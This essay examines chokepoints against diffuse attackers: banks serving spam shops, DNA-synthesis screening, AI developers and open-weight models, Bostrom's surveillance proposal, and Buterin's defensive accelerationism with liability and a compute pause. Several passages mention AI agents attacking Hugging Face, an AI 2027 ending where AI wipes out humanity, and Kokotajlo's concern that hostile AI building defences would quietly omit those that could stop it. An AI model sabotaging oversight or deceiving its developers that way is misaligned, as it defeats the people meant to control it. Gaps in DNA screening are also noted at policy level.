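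*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) followed 40 of the businesses that ran these shops and paid spammers a commission. It examined what happened after each of 233 payment accounts went out of use. The table compares accounts that had drawn a complaint with those that hadn't.

| What happened next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Business used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
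| Business moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| Researchers could no longer buy anything | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced many businesses to change banks but hardly increased the share that stopped selling. But a business that changed banks could lose the income its old bank had held back, often more than $1 million, while a test purchase cost a few tens of dollars.

Complaints worked much better against pirated software than against medicines. Sales of software stopped in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint, compared with 8 of 44 without one. Sales of medicines stopped in 4 of 32 cases after a complaint, a slightly lower share than without one. These numbers are small, but messages between sellers support the finding. One software business told its spammers that it was closing until it found a new bank, and a forum member wrote that all the others had closed too.

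McCoy and colleagues attribute the success to persistence. A large software company complained about every business selling pirated copies, and complained again whenever one opened a new account. Banks had little reason to accept a client who would bring them another warning within weeks. Complaints about medicines were less thorough, and that trade was larger and more profitable.

The surviving businesses found ways round the pressure. Some sold unbranded versions of drugs to give brand owners less to complain about. In 2010 about 90% of medicine sales carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study nearly 70% carried a false one, such as the code for groceries. Other sellers demanded identity documents to keep investigators out, which also drove away real customers. One spammer reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through. *Bullet-Proof Credit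 Card Processing*, a later talk by McCoy, reports that the problem had grown, with crooked payment companies sharing blacklists of suspected investigators.

Pressure on banks also depends on whether the card networks are willing to apply it. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte*, an investigation into why the networks rarely shut down scammers, reported that the Mastercard official in charge of merchant fraud control had friends whose businesses needed access to the network. Visa and Mastercard earn fees on dishonest sales too, so outsiders may have to keep complaining.

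### Companies that make DNA to order

Biologists often order DNA online from companies that build it from a list of letters. If those companies check orders for dangerous sequences, they can stop someone who has the instructions for a virus but not the material. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a goal of more than 80% of suppliers screening both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

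If 80% of suppliers screen orders and 90% of those recognise a dangerous one, 72% of all suppliers would stop it. An attacker who chose a supplier at random would have a 28% chance of getting the DNA, rising to 81% if he could try five. If he knew which suppliers didn't screen, he would order from one of those. Monrad and colleagues therefore want suppliers' policies to leave attackers unsure where an order might get through. Reporting the orders they stop also helps, because an attacker who picks at random would then have a 72% chance of coming to the authorities' attention on his first try.

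On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that makes voluntary screening mandatory for part of the market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more letters, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test suppliers with trial orders, much as the spam researchers tested shops.

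The policy also covers benchtop machines, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. A new machine will have to block any job that an approved screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The heaviest penalties fall on the buyers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. Laboratories therefore avoid uncertified suppliers, which gives those suppliers a reason to start screening. This works on any supplier that wants federally funded customers. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore it, however, and an attacker with his own money would look for such a supplier.

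NTI wants Congress to extend screening to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would move toward this. Major American DNA companies support a law covering the whole market, understandably, since firms that screen have to compete with firms that save money by not screening. The existing policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and a later president could change it.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the policy, quotes biosecurity experts who call it progress but see several gaps. Esvelt, who proposed screening as a way of delaying biological attackers, worries that someone could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules don't cover machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without ordering any. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy isn't sure NIST will get enough money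 for the work.

The rules apply only in the United States, but they could have some influence abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to keep their American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing similar measures. The threat of losing market access is useful against a large exporter, but it won't affect a small firm that sells only in its home country.

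### AI developers and public weights

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers is also a promising chokepoint. It can see what users ask for, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. It may do too little of this if the harm from an attack falls on other people. Legal liability, which the programmer Vitalik Buterin also recommends, would give the developer a reason to do more.

How much liability American developers face is unsettled. California is suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but in November 2026 a White House task force recommended that federal regulators be more lenient. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the task force wants agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks, and to allow at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses in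 good faith. *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (Marchive, 2026) reports that the leniency would extend to AI companies whose own models carry out attacks.

Leniency could encourage companies to report attacks that they would otherwise hide, and defenders need those reports. But a company that expects to be forgiven for an attack has less reason to prevent one. A regulator could avoid much of this conflict by not penalising companies for the weaknesses they report, while still penalising them for skipping basic precautions.

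Liability is much harder to make effective for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without the developer's help. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced a new open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said it had removed cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026) calls the company's account of the work unusually frank for a product launch in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

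The model now fails about twice as often as it would have, but that matters little to a hacker who can try again. If every attempt costs the same, the average cost of a success rises by only 12%. The previous Kimi model scored 33%, so the removal undid about a sixth of the improvement over it. A model can evidently learn a lot about hacking from material that isn't about hacking, probably because much of the work is ordinary programming and reasoning. Removing more would probably make the model worse at work its customers want.

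Moonshot's approach still has an advantage over teaching a model to refuse. People who have the weights can retrain a model to stop refusing, whereas they have to supply missing knowledge themselves. But only one skilled person needs to add that knowledge, because he can then share the retrained model with everyone else, and Moonshot can't recall the copies.

A developer of open-weight models is therefore a chokepoint only until it publishes the weights. Regulators who want to use that chokepoint have to influence what the developer tests, removes or withholds before release. They also have to influence every other developer with a comparable model, because attackers need only one model that was released without precautions.

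Hardware may provide another chokepoint for a while. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) puts the new model in the three-trillion-parameter class. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Many users will have to rent machines, and the rental companies could check their customers. These checks will help less as smaller models improve.

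### When a chokepoint fails

The table shows the easiest way round each chokepoint and what makes it difficult.

| Chokepoint | Way round it | What makes that difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that take payments for spam | Another bank or a false category code | Delay, lost income and fewer customers |
| DNA suppliers | A supplier that doesn't screen | Not knowing which suppliers those are |
| New benchtop DNA machines | An older machine | Getting access to one |
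| AI run by its developer | An open-weight model | Models that are some months behind |
| Developers of open-weight models | A copy that somebody has retrained | The cost of hardware |

Whether a substitute payment method works depends on whether the payer can refuse it. Some sellers of pirated software tried taking Bitcoin after they lost their banks, but had little success because customers could buy cheap software elsewhere. Ransomware gangs can insist on cryptocurrency because their victims can't choose another gang, so pressure on card networks doesn't affect them.

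A chokepoint can also fail because a state protects the supplier. The US government can fine an American bank, but it has much less power over a money launderer in a country that tolerates him. If ten suppliers can each serve the whole market and nine of them stop serving attackers, the attackers can all move to the tenth. The nine lose business, but attacks become little harder unless the tenth is slow, expensive or untrustworthy.

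Copying does the most lasting damage because it removes the need for a supplier. A government that loses control of a bank may regain it when the politics change, but it can't take back a file that thousands of people have. Defenders then have to rely on something else that attackers need but can't copy, such as laboratory equipment, or on defences that work against everybody.

### Bostrom's case for preventive policing

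Both of those might fail as well, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No supplier could have blocked attackers, because those things are everywhere. Cities have no good defence against nuclear explosions, and the threat of punishment wouldn't have stopped someone willing to die.

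Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little ability to stop crimes before they happen, the world has little ability to solve problems that need global cooperation, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people who would welcome mass destruction. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay replying to Bostrom, quotes a definition of devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade.

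If one person in a million would use such a bomb, that is about 8,000 people. To keep the chance of any success down to 5%, the police could miss, on average, only about one attacker in 156,000. Ordinary detective work can't come close to that. Bostrom therefore describes a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. He also considers restricting research and changing people's motives, but doubts that either would be reliable enough. Surveillance would have to cover every country, since one that refused could endanger all the others.

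The argument depends on a condition that many of its critics doubt. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Bostrom's bomb is hypothetical, and he stipulated that it is easy to build and impossible to defend against. A pandemic is the closest real equivalent, but defenders have more options against it, from screening DNA orders to cleaning indoor air.

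Surveillance would also flag many innocent people. If the software caught all 8,000 attackers but wrongly flagged one person in 10,000, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people, who would make up about 99% of the suspects. Officers could review each recording before acting, but they would face the same problem with false alarms as BioWatch, and wrongful arrests might create new enemies.

People worry most that a government able to watch everyone could crush any opposition. A worldwide dictatorship might last for centuries and could itself count as a catastrophe. Bostrom recognises this danger, and his defenders can reply that even a bad government may be better than the end of civilisation. That reply is strong if somebody has already drawn a black ball, but much weaker as a reason to build the system beforehand, when nobody may ever draw one. If such a system had a 1% chance each year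 of falling into a dictator's hands, the chance over 50 years would be about 39%. Waiting avoids that risk, but a worldwide system would take years to build, and someone might use the new technology within days.

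## The bet made by defensive accelerationism

Bostrom's remedy for a world that can't block attackers is to watch everyone. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants defences good enough to make such surveillance unnecessary. He proposed defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and developed it in *d/acc* (2025). He argues that people should build technologies that make defence easier relative to attack, without giving central authorities more power.

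Nielsen (2024) traces "differential technological development", the idea of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Buterin emphasizes democracy and building things more than holding things back.

He thinks the two halves belong together. Switzerland could leave most power to its provinces partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Where attack is easy, he expects fighting until the strongest party rules everyone else.

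The defences Buterin proposes include infrastructure that keeps working in a war (such as satellite internet), protection from disease, and computer security. He also wants "info-defence" against scams and falsehoods, where people may disagree about who the attacker is. His favourite example is Community Notes on the social network X, which displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum rate as helpful.

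### Denial without the name

Neither essay discusses deterrence or retaliation directly, but Buterin repeatedly prefers defending against attacks to pursuing attackers. In *My techno-optimism* he writes that a more secure internet reduces the need to invade people's privacy and use dubious diplomacy to go after individual hackers. He also calls artificial plagues unattributable, which shows why he expects little from punishment. That claim is too strong, since investigators can sometimes trace engineered DNA to a laboratory.

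Buterin comes closest to a theory of punishment when he discusses Gitcoin Grants, a scheme that lets people direct money to projects they think benefit the public. He proposed that people should also be able to pay $1 to reduce a project's funding, and many users hated the idea. He thinks groups are much worse at responding to bad behaviour than to good, so even democratic organisations often leave penalties to a central board. If he is right, punishment tends to need a central authority, while people can set up defences such as locks on their own. That would be a good reason to pair defence with decentralisation, but one unpopular funding rule is weak evidence for his claim about groups.

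He does like one kind of penalty, because it works on people nobody has identified. In a 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he described a cryptographic proof that a website's visitor is a real person, without revealing which person. The same visitor always produces the same code, so a site could ban a spammer and prevent them from returning under a new name. The threat of a ban gives anonymous people something to lose, but it doesn't work against a hacker who gets in through a software flaw, because the hacker doesn't need an account.

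The Course Correct's essay on the offence-defence balance makes the link to deterrence explicit. It includes deterred attackers in its best case for defensive technology, but doubts that there would be much deterrence. Buterin's position can hold even if that doubt is correct, because a patch or an air filter still works when it deters nobody.

### The argument in five premises

The premises below are a reconstruction from Buterin's essays, which don't set out the argument step by step. The second premise is only implied. The other column gives the obvious alternative if a premise is false.

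| Premise | What to do if it is false |
|---|---|
| 1. Dangerous capabilities will spread | Keep them scarce |
| 2. Threats of punishment will not restrain enough of those who hold them | Spend more on catching attackers |
| 3. Deliberate effort can make defence cheaper relative to attack | Suppress the knowledge or watch everyone |
| 4. The defences will be in use in time | Slow the dangerous technology down |
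| 5. They can work without central control | Let an authority run them |

If all five premises are true, society should put far more effort into decentralised defence. A premise can hold for hacking but not for biology, so the bet could succeed in only some fields.

### Spread and punishment

*d/acc* argues that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now. According to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*, Buterin also said in 2026 that plans relying on safeguards in AI models and in tools for making biological material are too fragile.

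One objection is that some capabilities have stayed scarce and others have spread without doing much harm. Buterin counts nuclear non-proliferation as a success so far, though he doubts that such restraint can last forever. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold, but biological attacks haven't become noticeably more common.

The genome record is less reassuring than it looks. If one capable person in a million would attempt a catastrophic attack, the chance that such a person exists is 0.1% among a thousand capable people and about 10% among 100,000. Capability could therefore spread a hundredfold, and most likely nobody would see an attack. The first premise is strongest for hacking, where anyone can download a model that is only months behind the best. It is weaker for biology as long as attackers need laboratory skill.

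The second premise has drawn a more direct challenge. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin argued for defences that "armor the sheep" more and "hunt down all the wolves" less. He was answering a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and, in one ending, wipes out humanity. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo agreed that armour is better where there is a choice, but replied that society deals with murder by hunting murderers because it can't feasibly give everyone body armour.

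Kokotajlo is right about murder, largely because armour is so expensive. At $500 each for 60 million people, it would cost $30 billion. If it prevented 300 murders in its first year, that would be $100 million per murder, and everyone would have to wear it constantly. A murderer has also usually been in the same place as the victim and left traces there. With software, by contrast, one repair can protect every user, and the hacker may never have entered the country. Kokotajlo's example therefore shows that the second premise isn't true of attackers in general, though it remains plausible for anonymous hackers and for loners who are ready to die.

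### What makes a technology defensive

The third premise is that people can tell which technologies favour defence. Buterin's best example is software. He asked 80,000 Hours to imagine a perfect bug-finder that everybody can use. Programmers would run it before releasing anything, and attackers would have no bugs left to exploit.

The bug-finder is just as useful to a hacker. It favours defence only because programmers can use it first and change their own code. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that nobody can rewrite the human body in the same way, so AI might favour defence in computing and attack in biology. Buterin proposed changing what surrounds the body instead, especially the air.

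His example of this is more demanding than it looks. *d/acc* describes an imaginary outbreak in 2042 that fades after 60% of people follow simple rules, wearing masks when a detector finds the virus and staying home if they test positive. If everyone mixes at random, then even if those people never caught the disease or passed it on, each case would still infect 40% as many others as before. The outbreak would therefore shrink only if cleaner air had already cut the number infected by each case to below 2.5. In the interview he considered a disease where each case infects 18 others and thought filtering might cut that to nine or less. At nine, the 60% who follow the rules would reduce it only to 3.6. For that outbreak to shrink, filters would have to block about 86% of transmission rather than half.

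Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, doubts that technologies will be easy to label as offensive or defensive, because most have both uses. Many countries have described their nuclear weapons as defensive. A country could also kill people by withholding a vaccine, though that wouldn't make the vaccine a weapon.

*Beyond Defensive Technology* proposes calling a technology defensive if it preserves the status quo by securing it against change, warning of threats to it, or restoring it after damage. This definition doesn't require an attacker, and it includes encryption, outbreak monitoring and fire sprinklers.

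But people don't always want to preserve the status quo. Research that makes AI models harder to manipulate would protect a hospital's system, but also a dictator's surveillance system from dissidents. In a comment on *The technology of liberalism*, a reader gives the extreme example of encryption that hides the mass torture of simulated beings. Defences can also encourage aggression, since a country with better bunkers may be more willing to start a war.

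Buterin accepts that some cases will be unclear and compares them to arguments about what counts as freedom. That answer is good enough for ransomware, because almost everyone wants hospitals to be safe from it, but not for weapons, because someone who builds a weapon to help one country defend itself can't choose who will use it in the next war. This is partly why he is wary of military technology.

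### Strong defence in one field and weak defence in another

Even a clearly defensive technology might make the world less safe overall. The Course Correct describes an imaginary country that builds impenetrable walls against a hostile neighbour. Their conflict had favoured attack, and the walls make it favour defence by three to one. A second neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, because the disease would come back across the border. The walls would stop the disease from coming back, so attack now has a 50-to-one advantage in the second conflict.

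The essay tentatively combines the two conflicts with a geometric mean, the square root of the product of their ratios. The result is √(3 × 0.02), or about 0.24, so attack still has roughly a fourfold advantage overall.

The Course Correct leaves open whether averaging is the right method, and for catastrophes it is a bad one. If stronger walls raised the first ratio from 3 to 50, the mean would be exactly 1, which suggests an even contest, but the second neighbour could still release the plague.

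Whether an attacker needs one route to work or several matters more. Buterin lists three ways in which an AI might take over the world: hacking computers, creating a plague and manipulating people. If any one would be enough and each defence is 90% reliable, the chance that at least one route works is 27%. Perfect computer security would lower that only to 19%. But an attacker who must both hack a DNA company and get a disease past the air filters has a 1% chance, and perfecting either defence reduces it to zero. Strong defence in one field can therefore make up for weak defence in another only when the attacker has to beat both.

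The walls example is also about rival states, which worry about what their neighbours will do next. The Course Correct accepts that it makes sense to treat society as the defender against a lone bioterrorist. Better air filters in Ohio don't give such a person a new reason to attack Portugal, although if he was already planning an attack, he might choose Portugal instead.

Nielsen's deeper worry is "recipes for ruin", technologies that would be trivial to make and able to threaten civilisation, much like Bostrom's black balls. He finds d/acc very sensible if none exist, but if some do, he calls it a good start that misses the main problem of how to avoid discovering them.

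Buterin replies mostly by attacking the alternative. He argues that universal surveillance isn't workable unless one power dominates the world, and that a powerful AI could take over a system of central control and turn it against people. These arguments support decentralised defences, but they don't show that a defence exists for every recipe. Nielsen prefers a policy of ignorance, but AI can now make discoveries that people missed, so somebody would have to keep both people and machines from looking.

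### Whether the defences will arrive in time

Buterin says the best objection to his first essay came from people worried about AI safety. They argued that if human-level AI is about three years away and superintelligence another three, there may not be time to build these defences. He gave some weight to both five-year and 500-year timelines, so he wanted people to work on defences for the whole range. But he accepted that speeding up defence isn't enough if timelines are short.

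Others think lack of time is not the only problem. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's response, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked people who expect defensive AI to stay ahead why nobody had built an AI to talk users out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Kokotajlo expected that by the time anyone could build the best defences, AI systems hostile to humans might be doing most of the building, and would quietly leave out whatever could stop them. Tom Davidson was more hopeful, suggesting that a company could ask human experts for their own list of the best defensive projects and become suspicious if its AI had missed a great one.

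That exchange is about a hostile superintelligence. Defenders facing ordinary hackers and terrorists are much less likely to have their own tools work against them, so their main worry is delay, much of it over money. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that many basic protections against airborne disease needed no coercion and perhaps $5 billion of government money at most, yet they weren't being put in place. He said this two years after the worst of a pandemic, when the case for them should have been easy to make.

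Nielsen points to the familiar problem that nobody wants to pay for protection that everyone shares. The makers of the Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times as much profit. He complains that Buterin's first essay doesn't say how to change the market.

The second essay suggests ways to divide money for public goods, including quadratic funding, in which a central pool adds to private donations and favours projects with many donors. In its simplest form, a project with 100 donors of $1 each receives $10,000, while a project with one donor of $100 receives only that $100. Buterin admits that this can become a popularity contest. Obscure software that thousands of other programs depend on may get nothing, even though the volunteers who maintain such software are struggling with AI-generated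 reports of flaws.

His newer scheme, "deep funding", is meant to fix this. Jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then estimate the comparisons the jurors didn't make, and the scheme favours the models whose estimates best match the jurors' answers. It might well send more money to neglected software, but it only divides up the money, which somebody still has to provide.

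### Defence without a centre

Buterin holds the fifth premise because he thinks the centre is often a source of danger itself. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne.

Several of the most successful defences nonetheless needed a government. Airlines screened passengers and European carmakers fitted immobilisers because the law required it. But no official can use an immobiliser to stop somebody's car, which suggests an answer to the objection. A government can require a defence without gaining any control over how people use it.

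The fifth premise is plausible in that limited sense, and Buterin seems to mean something like it, since he accepts some government intervention to prevent a worse loss of freedom later. The premise fails for defences that require continuing decisions about whom to block, such as a national filter for malicious websites, where somebody has to maintain the list. Buterin warns that the operators of central chokepoints can use them to collect information or exclude people. This is a fair objection to many of the measures that work best against anonymous criminals.

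Decentralisation also takes work to maintain. At one time, more than 70% of the computers securing Ethereum ran the same program, so one flaw could have affected most of the network. The share later fell below 45%, which Buterin credits to deliberate effort by the community rather than to the market. He therefore doubts that many competing superintelligent AIs would stay in balance by themselves. Nielsen is more pessimistic. Anyone may legally modify open-source software, but very few people have the skill, so power stays with those who make the tools.

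### Liability and a pause button

In his 2025 essay, Buterin accepts that defence might come too late and proposes other measures in case it does. The first is legal liability for harm done with AI. He prefers this to detailed rules, which go out of date quickly. For example, a failed Californian bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within a year the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for a reported $6 million.

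Liability is a threat of punishment. It differs from the threats that fail against diffuse attackers mainly in whom it is aimed at.

| Who would be liable | Can a court usually find them? | What they might do to avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Honest ones, yes | Choose AI tools that follow instructions |
| Deployers, who offer AI as a service | Yes | Monitor and refuse customers |
| Developers | Yes | Test models and limit what they can do |
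| Owners of equipment that an AI hijacks | Yes | Secure the equipment |

Buterin prefers user liability because the user decides what the AI does. Users may be poor or anonymous, but he argues that the average customer is neither, so developers would still want to sell products that keep their customers out of court. This incentive works for accidents but does little to stop someone who means to do harm with a privately run copy of a model, and he concedes that somebody with more resources has to be liable too.

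He only suggests making the owners of hijacked equipment liable, but the idea fits d/acc best because it uses the threat of punishment to get owners to invest in denial. Consider a company with a 1% chance each year that an AI will take over its computers. A takeover would cost the company $1 million and other people $10 million. Security that removes the risk costs $50,000 a year. The company's own expected loss is $10,000 a year, so it doesn't buy the security. If it is also liable for other people's losses, its expected loss rises to $110,000, so it does buy the security. But a firm worth only $2 million can't lose more than that, or $20,000 a year on average, so it still has no reason to buy. The owner of an old home router has even less to lose. Such a rule would also punish victims, as a ban on ransom payments does, and courts would have to decide how much security was reasonable.

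Liability has another large gap. Buterin thinks militaries are the likeliest cause of an AI catastrophe, and nobody can easily sue them.

If Vitalik Buterin concluded that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the computing power available worldwide by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would contain a component that stops them unless they receive three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would authorise every such chip in the world, so nobody could shut down a rival's machines and keep their own running. Consumer computers would be exempt.

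A pause is mainly disruption, because it would stop the innocent as well as the guilty. The threat of one would also have some effect, since AI companies would lose a great deal of money in a pause and so have a reason to avoid incidents that might trigger it. That incentive is weak, though, because a reckless company would keep all the profit from its recklessness but share the cost of the pause with the whole industry. Like liability, the scheme depends on parties who are easy to find, here a few chipmakers and the owners of very large data centres.

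It also fits poorly with the fifth premise. Any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI by refusing to sign. If each had a 5% chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 14%. Buterin argues that the ability to pause AI burdens developers little until somebody uses it, and that equal treatment is safer than letting one country dominate. He calls both liability and the pause stopgaps, because the same AI capabilities will eventually run on ordinary laptops. They are meant to give people time to build the defences.

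### What people have built so far

The money behind the idea came from Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency. In 2021 somebody gave Buterin a huge quantity of the coins, and he gave much of it away. An Indian Covid-19 relief fund turned its share into about $470 million. It spent over half of that on relief and on India's medical infrastructure, and another part went to Balvi, which funds open-source projects against airborne disease. These include germicidal lamps, cheap air testing, vaccines and software that scans public data for outbreaks.

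The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, sold its share for around $500 million, though Buterin had expected it to get $10–25 million at most. BingX reports that he no longer feels closely aligned with the institute because it has moved towards political and cultural campaigning about AI. According to MEXC, he supports some of its recent work but fears that biosafety restrictions could eventually lead to a ban on open-source AI. He would rather fund secure hardware and pandemic detection. So one of the largest gifts from the windfall has gone partly towards promoting the kind of regulation that d/acc was meant to make less necessary.

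Investors and companies have taken up the name too. Entrepreneur First, a British startup incubator, launched a defensive acceleration programme in 2024 that paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. OpenAI describes its Rosalind Biodefense project as a way to advance defensive acceleration in biology. In January 2026, ForkLog reported that Buterin would work on open and verifiable software and hardware, including the chips.

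These efforts show that the idea attracts money and talent, but they are weak evidence that it protects people. Even the whole $470 million was less than a tenth of the $5 billion that Buterin thought basic protections against airborne disease might cost. Governments have far more to spend, and some are paying for similar defences. Britain's Cyber Shield would fit d/acc fairly well where organisations keep control of the agents on their own systems, but rather badly where the state decides which websites the whole country can reach.
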